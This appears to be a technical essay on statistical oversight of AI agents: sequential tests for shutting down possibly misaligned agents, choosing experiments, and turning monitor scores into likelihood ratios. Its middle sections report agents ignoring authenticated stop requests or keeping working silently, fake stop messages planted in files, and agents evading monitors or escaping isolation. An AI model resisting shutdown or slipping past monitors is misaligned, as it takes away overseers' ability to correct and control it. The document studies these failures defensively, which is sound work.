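Only the shutdown boundary has to move in this case, because an aligned agent doesn't escape and the overseer loses nothing by failing to clear it in time. In Frazier and Yu's model, the deadline is equally bad under both hypotheses, so the tester has to hurry towards either verdict. Their assumption that the deadline is independent of the observations may also fail here, because an agent preparing to escape may raise more flags, and one that detects suspicion may try sooner.

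The end of an agent's assignment is also a deadline, but if F is fixed, the shutdown threshold rises as that deadline approaches, because little harm is left to prevent.

A deadline alone does not make a test act quickly. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a tester who must limit false alarms and gets the same reward for a correct detection at any time before a fixed deadline. The best test is the ordinary fixed-length one, which normally waits until the end. If each result is either positive or negative, the test can stop early once no later result could change the verdict. The 234-task test in the running example could stop at the seventh flag. The tester has a reason to stop sooner than that only if the reward falls with time, as it does for an overseer who counts the harm from every task.

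### Whether agents obey a stop request

Some stop orders are only messages to the agent. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents obey them by inserting stop requests at different points in recorded work on software tasks and observing what the agent did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorised operator. The main experiment had 63,000 tests across seven models, three sets of tasks and six kinds of request.

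Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard collections of programming tasks, and in 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of at most 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine.

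Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Most non-compliant agents in these tests kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an overseer who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them. Some models were also too willing to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop request in files that the agent read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. An outsider who can plant such a message can cause the false-shutdown loss F even when there is no evidence against the agent.

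If 11.7% of misaligned agents ignored every stop order and all aligned agents obeyed, the overseer's threshold would rise only modestly, from 41 to about 47, because each order would prevent slightly less harm on average. The damage done by agents that kept working after the order would matter much more than this adjustment. An overseer therefore needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, such as preventing the model from producing output, as Control Room does.

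A refusal might be evidence of misalignment, but these results don't show how strong that evidence is. On Terminal-Bench, the agents' most common reason for refusing was that the request looked suspicious, which a careful aligned agent might also say. Other agents refused because they wanted to finish the job. Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, and it took this as a reason to work faster.

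The experiment tested goals that came from the task, so a misaligned agent with goals of its own might resist more often. Biyani and colleagues counted an agent as compliant if it replied that it was terminating, which does not prove that a running process would have stopped permanently. They also sent every shutdown request themselves, so an agent that could persuade its operator never to send one would have passed the test.

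## Choosing which test to run next

So far, the overseer's only evidence has been the monitor's flags on the agent's ordinary work. Most overseers can also give the agent a test task in an isolated environment, audit the code it has written, or have a person read the full record of a task. These options differ in how much they reveal and in how much harm a misaligned agent can do in the meantime.

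In principle, the overseer could add each available test to the Bellman equation and solve it as before. This is feasible with two hypotheses, but the exact solution soon becomes impractical with many kinds of misalignment, because the overseer has to track a separate probability for each. The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a much simpler procedure in his 1959 paper *Sequential Design of Experiments*.

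### Chernoff's procedure

An experiment here means any source of evidence the overseer can choose. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis that makes the results so far most probable.
2. Choose the experiment, or random mix of experiments, that best separates this hypothesis from its rivals.
3. Run the experiment and update the likelihoods.
4. Stop when the results are at least 1/c times as probable under the leading hypothesis as under any rival, where c is the cost of one observation as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision.

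If a wrong decision is as bad as 1,000 observations, the procedure stops at a ratio of 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

The second step needs a precise meaning for "best separates". Let D_ij(u) be the average number of nats that experiment u provides for hypothesis i over hypothesis j when i is true. Let q(u) be the share of observations that go to experiment u. When hypothesis i is in the lead, Chernoff's procedure chooses the shares that achieve

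max over q of [ min over rivals j of Σ_u q(u) D_ij(u) ]

The sum is the average evidence per observation against one rival. The minimum corresponds to the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum is the fastest rate at which evidence against that rival can accumulate.

Suppose an overseer thinks an agent is probably aligned but might be leaking data or sabotaging code. A network check provides 0.04 nats of evidence against leaking, and a code audit provides 0.01 nats against sabotage. Neither test provides evidence against the other possibility. If the overseer ran only network checks, they would never rule out sabotage. The best mix is one network check for every four audits, which provides an average of 0.008 nats per test against each possibility.

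With only one rival hypothesis, the overseer doesn't need to mix experiments, because the most informative one is at least as good as any combination. Chernoff's original version also ignores distinctions that don't affect the verdict. If leaking is the leading hypothesis, the overseer only has to separate it from alignment, since leaking and sabotage would both lead to a shutdown.

In a sequential test, the best experiment to run next can depend on which hypothesis is ahead, even when there are only two. One experiment may be best for confirming misalignment and another for confirming alignment, so the earlier results help the overseer choose. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) proves that this adaptation isn't needed in a test with two hypotheses and a large, fixed number of observations, because repeating one well-chosen experiment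 makes the worst error rate fall as fast as it would under any adaptive plan.

### What "asymptotically optimal" means

Wald's test is exactly optimal for its error rates, but Chernoff's procedure is only asymptotically optimal. This means that as the loss from an error grows without limit relative to the loss from an observation, the ratio of the procedure's total expected loss to the lowest possible approaches 1.

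*Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) distinguishes two levels of asymptotic optimality, based on how much more a procedure costs than the best possible one. At the first level, which is Chernoff's, this extra cost becomes a negligible fraction of the total as the penalty for errors grows, but it can still increase without limit. At the second, the extra cost stays below a fixed number however large the penalty becomes. The paper gives a procedure that reaches the second level under a condition that always holds for two hypotheses. In a real problem, the fixed number may still be large compared with the total cost.

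The guarantee also assumes a fixed number of hypotheses. An overseer who lists more kinds of misalignment, and wants to know which one is present, needs more observations to tell them apart. Naghshvar and Javidi show that if the list is long enough and the penalty for an error is small enough, the best policy is to guess at random without collecting any evidence. An overseer who only wants to decide whether to shut the agent down can avoid part of this problem by not trying to identify the kind of misalignment.

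### Evidence per unit of harm

Chernoff's formula counts observations, so it treats an hour of live work and an hour in isolation as equally costly. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, let each experiment have its own cost, c(u). They change one thing in the procedure, which is to divide the evidence by the average cost:

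max over q of [ min over rivals j of Σ_u q(u) D_ij(u) ] / Σ_u q(u) c(u)

The stopping rule stays the same. This version is provably asymptotically optimal for total cost, even when each result depends on the one before it.

In their example, an event is happening at one of three locations, each of which has a sensor. A sensor gives a positive reading with probability p if the event is at its location and 1 − p if it isn't. If the event seems to be at the first location, a reading from the first sensor helps distinguish that location from both of the others, while a reading from either of the other sensors helps distinguish it from only one. The first sensor is therefore the best choice unless it costs more than the other two combined, in which case the tester should alternate between those two.

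An overseer needs costs that depend on the hypothesis as well, since live work is harmful only if the agent is misaligned. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* states the rule for a cost c(i,u), which is the cost of experiment u if hypothesis i is true. When i is in the lead, the tester maximises

[ min over rivals j of Σ_u q(u) D_ij(u) ] / Σ_u q(u) c(i,u)

If the maximum is R_i and the largest error probability is P_max, the expected total cost when i is true is approximately

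ln(1/P_max) / R_i

and no other procedure can do better in the limit as P_max approaches zero. Besides positive costs, the result requires that every outcome be possible under every hypothesis.

This extension has less support than the rest of the theory. The paper takes the result from Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, whose proof covers only c(u), and asserts in a footnote that it generalises to c(i,u). This is plausible because the proof deals with one true hypothesis at a time, and once the hypothesis is fixed, c(i,u) depends only on the experiment.

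### Live work or an isolated test

Suppose the overseer in the running example can either watch the agent's live work or test the agent in isolation. If the agent is misaligned, each live task provides the usual 0.0413 nats of evidence and does 1 unit of harm. If it is aligned, each live task provides 0.0247 nats, and monitoring it causes a loss of 0.05 units.

The isolated test provides 0.010 nats of evidence on average, whether the agent is aligned or misaligned. A test would do this if misaligned agents gave a suspicious result about 53.5% of the time and aligned ones about 46.5%. If the agent is aligned, running the test loses 1 unit because the agent does no useful work during it. If the agent is misaligned, the expected harm is 0.05, since isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. These figures assume that the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave better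 during it.

| | Nats per unit of loss if misaligned | Nats per unit of loss if aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Live work | 0.0413 / 1 = 0.04 | 0.0247 / 0.05 = 0.49 |
| Isolated test | 0.010 / 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.010 / 1 = 0.01 |

Under this rule, the overseer therefore chooses isolated tests when misalignment is more likely and live work when alignment is more likely. If the overseer wants both error rates at 1%, the formula for total loss gives about 23 units of harm for a misaligned agent, compared with about 111 from live work alone. For an aligned agent, it gives a loss of about 9, compared with about 460 from isolated tests alone.

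The estimate of 23 units is far too low for an agent with a 1% prior probability of misalignment. With that prior, the overseer initially believes a misaligned agent is probably aligned, so it watches the agent do live work until the evidence outweighs the prior. The formula leaves out this period because it becomes a negligible share of the total as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

The next table estimates how much the period matters for a group of 100 agents, one of which is misaligned, with F = 1,000. No published work appears to contain this comparison. In the first row, the overseer uses only live work and shuts an agent down at odds of 24 to 1, the best cut-off found earlier. In the other rows, the overseer uses isolated tests while the probability of misalignment is above the stated level and live work otherwise, and shuts the agent down at odds of about 100 to 1. The figures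 leave out the 0.05 per task for monitoring aligned agents' live work, which is nearly the same under all three rules.

| Rule | Harm by the misaligned agent | Isolated tests of aligned agents | Mistaken shutdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live work only | 203 | 0 | 25 | 228 |
| Isolated tests above 50% | 165 | 54 | 10 | 229 |
| Isolated tests above 80% | 190 | 11 | 10 | 211 |

Switching to isolated tests at 50%, when misalignment becomes more likely than not, is no better than never using them. The misaligned agent does less harm, but about 150 of the remaining 165 units of harm still come from live work, and the tests waste the time of aligned agents that were flagged a few times by chance.

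The asymptotic advantage appears only when the stakes are much higher. If F were 1,000,000, the total would be about 395 with live work alone, 267 with a switch at 50% and 249 with a switch at 80%. The totals for the two switching points still differ by 18 units, but that is a smaller fraction of the whole. The fraction approaches zero as F grows, so the overseer can't use a theory of the limit alone to decide where to switch.

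A better rule, based on the Bellman equation, is to choose the experiment with the lowest expected loss per nat of evidence at the current probability of misalignment. When evidence arrives in small steps, the value of one more nat depends only on that probability, whichever experiment provides it. At 50%, a live task and an isolated test both have an expected loss of about 0.53, but the live task is the better choice because it provides about three times as much evidence. The two are equally good at about 80%. The rule is only approximate in the running example, where flags provide evidence in large steps, but switching experiments anywhere between 75% and 80% gives nearly the same total.

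How the overseer defines the leading hypothesis also matters. Chernoff's procedure chooses the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior. A single flag on the first task therefore makes misalignment the leading hypothesis, although its posterior probability is only 4.8%. Under this rule, the average aligned agent would go through about 54 isolated tests, which adds more than 5,000 units of loss for the group of 100. Naghshvar and Javidi avoid this mistake by comparing posterior probabilities instead. The two versions are equally good in the limit, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed prior.

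### When the first guess is wrong

Every procedure of this kind chooses experiments to confirm its current guess. If the guess is wrong, those experiments may be poor at revealing the truth.

*Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak, 2022) measures this problem with an upper bound on the number of observations Chernoff's procedure needs at a given error rate. One term in the bound covers confirmation, when the right hypothesis is in the lead and the procedure gathers evidence at the best rate. Another covers exploration, when the procedure is still choosing experiments for the wrong hypothesis and may gather evidence much more slowly. Chernoff's own analysis left out the exploration term because that term doesn't grow as the permitted error rate shrinks.

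In one of their examples, with two experiments, three hypotheses and a permitted error rate of 10%, the confirmation term is about 3.4 and the exploration term about 300,000. The bound is an upper limit, so a real run could be much shorter. But the example shows that the asymptotic formula can be of little use for predicting how long a test with ordinary error rates will take.

An overseer can face the same problem if live work is expected to cause very little loss when the agent is aligned. Suppose live work provides only 0.0005 nats per task and causes a loss of 0.001 if the agent is aligned. It then provides 0.5 nats per unit of loss, compared with 0.01 for the isolated test, so an overseer following the rule chooses live work as long as the agent is more likely to be aligned than misaligned. If the agent is misaligned and does 1 unit of harm per task, it does 2,000 units for each nat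 of evidence. Starting from a 1% prior probability of misalignment, it would do about 9,200 units before that probability reached 50% and the overseer switched to isolated tests. An overseer who compared expected losses at the current probability would switch at about 5%, after about 3,200 units.

Chernoff's proof also requires every experiment to provide some evidence about every pair of hypotheses. The network check and the code audit fail this condition because each provides no evidence about one kind of misalignment. Nitinawarat and colleagues remove the condition by having the procedure occasionally choose an experiment at random, regardless of which hypothesis is leading. This guarantees that every hypothesis is eventually tested.

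The explorations have to be frequent enough to correct a wrong guess but rare enough not to affect the total cost in the long run. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli schedule them on tasks whose numbers are the powers of some number slightly above 1, rounded up. With 1.1, for example, the overseer would choose a test at random on about 58 of the first 1,000 tasks but only about 24 of the next 9,000. They acknowledge that switching back and forth indefinitely may be impractical, and point to a 1963 design by Kiefer and Sacks that explores first and then switches once.

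Naghshvar and Javidi use the current probabilities to decide when to explore. Their first policy has two phases:

- While no hypothesis has a probability above some threshold, which must be more than 50%, the policy uses the mix of experiments that best separates the closest pair of hypotheses.
- Once a hypothesis passes the threshold, the policy uses Chernoff's mix for that hypothesis. It goes back to exploring if the probability falls below the threshold again.

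The two-phase policy is asymptotically optimal in Chernoff's sense, and it requires only that, for each pair of hypotheses, some experiment separates them. But in tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Chernoff's original procedure did better when every experiment was informative about every hypothesis, because the two-phase policy uses observations on a fixed exploration mix that may be unnecessary.

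The two-phase policy also does little for an overseer who starts out wrongly confident that the agent is aligned. If the prior probability of misalignment is 1% and the threshold for alignment is 80%, the policy goes straight to the second phase and starts exploring only when flags have raised the probability of misalignment to 20%. A misaligned agent that raises few flags in live work could do a lot of harm before then. Scheduled explorations don't depend on the prior, so they would at least guarantee some isolated tests, but every aligned agent would have to be tested too.

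### Uneven and unpredictable costs

The cost of an experiment may also vary between runs. One isolated test might finish in minutes while another runs for hours. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* adapts both Chernoff's procedure and Naghshvar and Javidi's first policy to variable costs. Both adaptations again aim to maximise expected evidence divided by expected cost.

According to the paper, an overseer should not score each experiment separately by evidence per unit of cost and always run the one with the highest score. This method fails for the overseer who wants to rule out both leaking and sabotage. Suppose a network check, which can rule out only leaking, costs 1, and a code audit, which can rule out only sabotage, costs 5. The network check scores 0.04 nats per unit of cost, and the audit scores 0.002. An overseer who followed these scores would run only network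 checks and never learn anything about sabotage. Choosing the mix with the highest ratio of average evidence to average cost still gives one network check to every four audits.

In a simulation, a tester had to identify which of four states a system was in by querying eight sensors. The simulation compared the original procedures with the cost-aware versions under three assumptions about how the costs varied. When the sensors had similar average costs, the cost-aware versions saved only 1.5% to 3%. In the other two cases, occasional queries were extremely expensive, and the average total cost fell from about 2,450 to 400 in one and from about 2,280 to 500 in the other. An overseer whose tests all cost about the same therefore has little to gain from the more complicated cost-aware rule.

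If costs build up while an experiment is running, the tester can also abandon it, bearing the costs so far without getting a result. A deadline reduces the average cost per result if an experiment that reaches it is expected to need more additional time than a new attempt would need in total. Suppose a test takes at least one hour and three hours on average, and its duration follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few runs last far longer than the rest. The best deadline is then about 3.4 hours, which reduces the average time per result from 3 hours to about 2.3, including the abandoned runs. A deadline of less than an hour and a half would raise the average above 3 hours.

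In the simulations, deadlines reduced the total cost by a further 33% and 24% in the two cases with occasional very expensive queries. Deadlines increased the total cost in the case with similar costs, because a query that had already run for some time was likely to finish soon.

These results assume that an experiment's harm and running time don't depend on which hypothesis is true. The assumption fails for harm from live work, and it could fail for running time too. If misaligned agents tend to stall during a test, a long run is evidence of misalignment. The overseer should therefore treat "did not finish by the deadline" as one of the test's possible outcomes and estimate how often each kind of agent produces it. Abandoning such runs without recording a result would discard evidence.

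## Getting likelihood ratios from monitors of real agents

In the running example, the overseer knows the rate at which the monitor flags each kind of agent. Monitors of real agents rarely come with both rates. Most produce a suspicion score after each step, for instance between 0 and 1, and the overseer has to work out how much evidence that score provides.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

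Suppose a developer trains a monitor on labelled runs, half of them by misaligned agents. Suppose also that the monitor is calibrated, so that 80% of the runs with a score of 0.8 really did come from misaligned agents. The odds of misalignment at that score are 4 to 1. But the odds in the training set were already 1 to 1, and only the change counts as evidence:

likelihood ratio = odds given the score ÷ odds in the training set

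The ratio here is 4, which would raise a 1% prior to 3.9%, not to 80%. If misaligned agents had produced only 10% of the training runs, making the training odds 1 to 9, the same score of 0.8 would have a ratio of 36 and would raise a 1% prior to about 27%.

If the monitor's scores aren't calibrated, the overseer can estimate likelihood ratios by counting how often scores in each range occur in misaligned runs and in aligned runs. If 60 of 1,000 misaligned runs and 20 of 1,000 aligned runs score between 0.8 and 0.9, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of about 3.

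*E-valuator* gives an example of how badly a calibrated score can mislead. A verifier (a program that scores an agent's steps) gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. An operator who wants to stop at most 1% of successful runs stops any run whose chance of success is below 1%. This rule stops about half of the successful runs. The low score corresponds to odds of failure of 199 to 1, but the odds across all runs are already 99.5 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.

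### Counting the same evidence twice

Many monitors reread the whole record after every step. If an agent runs a suspicious command at step 3, the score may stay high at steps 4 to 7 because the command is still in the record. Suppose each of these five scores has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. An overseer who multiplied the ratios would get 1,024 and raise the probability from 1% to 91%. If the later scores only repeat the first, the correct combined ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 3.9%.

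Flags are often only partly dependent. Suppose an aligned agent that has just been flagged has a 40% chance of being flagged again on its next task, because it's still working on the project that set off the monitor. A misaligned agent has a 50% chance. The first flag has a likelihood ratio of 5, as before, but the second has a ratio of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. Together they multiply the odds of misalignment by 6.25 instead of 25, which raises the probability to about 6% instead of 20%.

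Two actions can also be informative together when neither is informative alone. Suppose aligned and misaligned agents each open a file of passwords in 20% of their runs and upload data to an outside server in 20%. Each action alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If misaligned agents do both in 15% of their runs and aligned agents do both in 4%, the combination has a likelihood ratio of 3.75.

The overseer therefore needs the probability of the whole sequence under each hypothesis. The ratio of these two probabilities equals the product of the ratios for each step, provided that each step's ratio accounts for all earlier steps. Wald's boundaries still limit the error rates if L is the correct ratio for a dependent sequence, because they are derived from the probabilities of whole records. The formulas for the length of the watch and the shutdown threshold F × D1/h are less robust, since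 they assume that evidence arrives at a steady average rate.

### Learning the ratio from labelled runs

*E-valuator*, by researchers at Genentech and several universities, learns the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence from examples. Its null hypothesis is that the current run will end in a correct answer, and its alternative is that the answer will be wrong. The operator needs a set of finished runs with a verifier's score for every step and a label for the final answer, and splits the set in half.

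The first half provides the ratio. For each step number t, a logistic regression takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the probability that the run will succeed. The method converts this estimate into

M_t = (odds of failure given scores 1 to t) ÷ (odds of failure in the labelled runs)

Because the regression sees the scores together, it can learn that a high score after another high score adds little.

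The method uses the second half to set the threshold. With the exact likelihood ratio, the operator could use the one-sided SPRT's threshold of 1/α, but with an estimated ratio, that threshold no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. A successful run causes a false alarm exactly when its highest M_t exceeds the threshold, so the method records the highest M_t in each successful run, sorts these values and picks one near the top as the threshold. It chooses the position so that, with probability at least 1−δ, the false-alarm rate is no more than α, where δ is the risk that an unlucky set of labelled runs makes the threshold too low.

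This requires at least ln δ / ln(1−α) successful runs in the second half. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 runs for a false-alarm rate α of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. The best shutdown rule in the running example stops only 0.024% of aligned agents. To guarantee that rate in the same way, an overseer would need about 12,500 complete histories of aligned agents.

The threshold does not depend on any failed runs, and the guarantee against extra false shutdowns holds even if the learned ratio is poor, though the test would then miss misaligned agents. This helps an overseer who has many records from aligned agents and few from misaligned ones. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones, so an update to the agent can invalidate it. The threshold would also be too high if some of the supposedly aligned records came from misaligned agents.

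The experiments used six sets of questions, three in mathematics and three in general knowledge, medicine and other subjects. Two of the three agents could call tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were weak, in that given a random successful run and a random failed one, they would score the successful run higher between 59% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

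False alarms stayed within the target on all six sets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the results with a target of 40% were:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio with the theoretical threshold 1/α, slightly randomised | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a measured threshold | 12% | 36% |
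| Learned ratio with a measured threshold (*E-valuator*) | 31% | 78% |

An alarm from the full method has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.31, or about 2.5, and a run without an alarm has a ratio of about 0.32. This is useful for saving computation, and on a set of competition mathematics problems the method kept 86% of the agent's accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. But an alarm is weak evidence for shutting down an agent, and a target of 40% would be far too lax for that decision.

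*E-valuator* detects failed tasks, not misalignment, and mentions detecting harmful runs only as a possible future use. An overseer could use the same mathematics to distinguish "aligned" from "misaligned" runs instead of "successful" from "failed" ones, but would need labelled runs by misaligned agents to learn the likelihood ratio.

### Detecting agents that get worse or are about to fail

*AgentAssay* avoids both the learned ratio and the dependence between steps. It scores each run as a pass or a fail and uses a fresh run for each observation, so the independence that Wald's test requires is plausible. The likelihood ratio is calculated from two pass rates that the tester chooses. If these are 90% for an unchanged agent and 80% for one that has got worse, a failed run has a ratio of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and a passed run has a ratio of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

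The paper reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78% in experiments with five models and three kinds of task. Wald's formulas predict a reduction of only about half, but 78% is plausible for agents that do better than the 90% standard. With the settings in the paper's worked example, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 trials instead of 109, an 82% reduction.

Recording only whether a run passed or failed discards most of what happened in it. *AgentAssay* also summarizes each run as a list of numbers that describe, for example, which tools the agent used. It reports that a test on these summaries detected changes 86% of the time where a pass-or-fail test detected none. An overseer could use such a test to notice a change in an agent's behavior, but the change might be harmless, and an agent that was misaligned from the start would show no change.

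Evidence can also arrive very unevenly within a run. For *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. The runs came from five sources, including customer-support conversations and agents that use software tools. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern. The raters knew how each run ended, so a monitor watching live might recognise the important turns even later.

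If misalignment appears in the same way, D1 is a misleading average within a single task. An agent might do most of its work before giving any sign of trouble, then produce nearly all the evidence in one or two steps. D1 is still useful for an overseer who counts whole tasks, but an alarm will often come too late to save the task that triggered it.

A common method trains a monitor to predict the final outcome from every partial record, including early ones with no sign of the outcome. Baidya and colleagues built a monitor that also learns which turns matter, using only the label for the whole run. This raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer support, but only from 92.5% to 94.6% on planning tasks in a text-based environment. They then trained a stopping rule that weighs accuracy against delay. The rule treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad, so an overseer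 whose values of F and M differ greatly would have to change it.

The monitor also costs 1,103 to 3,749 times less per decision than asking GPT-5.2 for its opinion at every turn, which cost one to three cents. This reduces the overseer's watching loss w.

### Accuracy and the value of a decision

If 1% of agents were misaligned, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, argue that a monitor should be judged by how much its alarms improve the decisions that follow, rather than by its accuracy. They study coding agents that may be stuck. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system abandons the attempt and starts again with the remaining budget.

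Let c be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and r the chance that a fresh attempt would. If the monitor raises an alarm on a fraction τ of failing attempts and φ of successful ones, restarting after an alarm changes the success rate by

(1−c)τr − cφ(1−r)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it loses. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and the monitor correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. With the same monitor, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt never succeeds and raises it by 35 if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

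The same accounting applies to a shutdown, although the paper doesn't cover it. Let H be the harm that shutting down a misaligned agent would prevent. If the overseer checks the monitor once and shuts the agent down after an alarm, the expected gain over never shutting down is pτH − (1−p)φF. At a 1% prior, with F = 1,000 and the same 90% accuracy, this is 0.009H − 99, which is positive only if H is above 11,000. If H is 1,000, this policy loses 90 units per agent on average.

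The experiments covered 194 runs on 19 programming problems. Restarting after 16 calls to the model appeared to raise the success rate by 2.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the gain came from a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 42 points, because that model often succeeded after the 16th call.

Jain and Vedam also propose an audit that recommends restarting or continuing only when confidence intervals for the two success rates don't overlap. It made no recommendation in any of 103 comparisons, and could not have made one, because each comparison used at most five attempts per option. Even if one option had succeeded five times and the other had failed five times, the intervals would have been about 15–100% and 0–85%, which overlap. The result shows that five attempts are far too few for a test this strict, not that restarts are useless.

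### What the published monitoring figures support

The most complete figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks potentially risky actions before they run and blocks any that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

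For the real actions, a block has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.004, or about 208, and an allowed action has a ratio of 0.17/0.996, or about 0.17. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. This hardly affects the ratio for a block, but the ratio for an allowed action could be from about 0.09 to 0.30.

These ratios compare dangerous actions with harmless ones, not misaligned agents with aligned ones. An aligned agent sometimes does dangerous things by mistake, and a misaligned agent spends much of its time on ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a misaligned agent's actions are dangerous and 0.1% of an aligned agent's are. The classifier would then block 1.23% of the misaligned agent's actions and 0.48% of the aligned agent's. The likelihood ratio for a blocked action falls from 208 to about 2.5, and D1 is about 0.004 nats per action, so about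 ten actions would provide as much evidence as one task in the running example.

Other tests of the same classifier gave very different results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 dangerous actions and 22 of 111 harmless ones. It allowed some actions without consulting the classifier, but it did no better on the ones the classifier checked. According to hyrax.dev, Anthropic later reported that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 143.

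| Test | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 83% | 0.4% | 208 |
| Anthropic, artificial data theft | 94% | 0.4% | 236 |
| besthub.dev, outside test | 19% | 20% | 0.96 |
| hyrax.dev, classifier | 89% | not given | unknown |
| hyrax.dev, human testers | 14% | not given | unknown |

In the outside test, a block was no evidence of danger. This result doesn't refute Anthropic's figures for ordinary work, because the scenarios were ambiguous by design and another language model, with some human checking, decided which actions counted as dangerous. But it does mean that an overseer can't apply a ratio measured on one mix of tasks to another. The last two rows can't give a ratio because a reviewer who blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

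Claude Code also has its own stopping rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user for instructions. If no user is available, it ends the process. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for three blocks would give about 9 million, but the blocks are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If it made the opposite mistake about a legitimate action, it could block every retry. The limit of 20 doesn't account for allowed actions, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach it after about 5,000 actions on average. Under Wald's test, with the invented rates above, about 124 allowed actions would cancel one block.

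OpenAI has published figures on a much larger scale, but they are less useful for estimating the likelihood ratio. Its monitor reads the records of almost all of OpenAI's internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of records over five months. None triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert. Many of the moderate alerts came from employees testing the system.

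If nearly all of these agents were aligned, the rate of moderate alerts for an aligned agent, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, is at most about 1 in 10,000. Such an alert has a ratio of at least about 5,000 if the monitor would raise one on half of a misaligned agent's records, but a ratio of 1 if a misaligned agent could keep its alert rate as low as an aligned agent's. The published figures are compatible with both ratios.

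OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. The article doesn't give the number of cases. If there were ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Employees are also more likely to report misbehavior that is easy to see, which should also be easier for a monitor to catch.

The absence of high-level alerts is strong evidence against some kinds of misalignment. An agent that triggered one alert per million records would almost certainly have triggered at least one in ten million. But the absence of alerts is no evidence about an agent that can avoid the monitor, or about work that the monitor doesn't cover, such as the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

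### Finding examples of misaligned agents

To estimate the numerator, an overseer needs records from agents known to be misaligned, and real examples are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 examples of dangerous actions, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to notice and label it. All 52 were cases of excessive eagerness, and the company says it doesn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The Hugging Face intrusion produced far more material, but its roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board and influenced one another, so they are closer to one independent example than to 1,200.

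The alternative is to make misaligned agents on purpose. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden aim, or instruct it to sabotage its work without being caught, and then run it in isolation. They can use the complete, labeled records to estimate flag rates and learn how flags cluster. They can also test whether the monitor responds to misalignment at all. If it flags the test models no more often than ordinary ones, the overseer has little reason to trust it to detect subtler misalignment.

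A good result with a test model is harder to interpret. The researchers choose the test model's goal and how often it acts on it, so its flag rate partly reflects their choices. The training may also leave traces, such as an unusual writing style, that a monitor learns to recognize instead of the misbehavior. And a deployed model that became misaligned by accident would have already passed the developer's checks, so it may be better than the test models at avoiding the behavior those checks look for.

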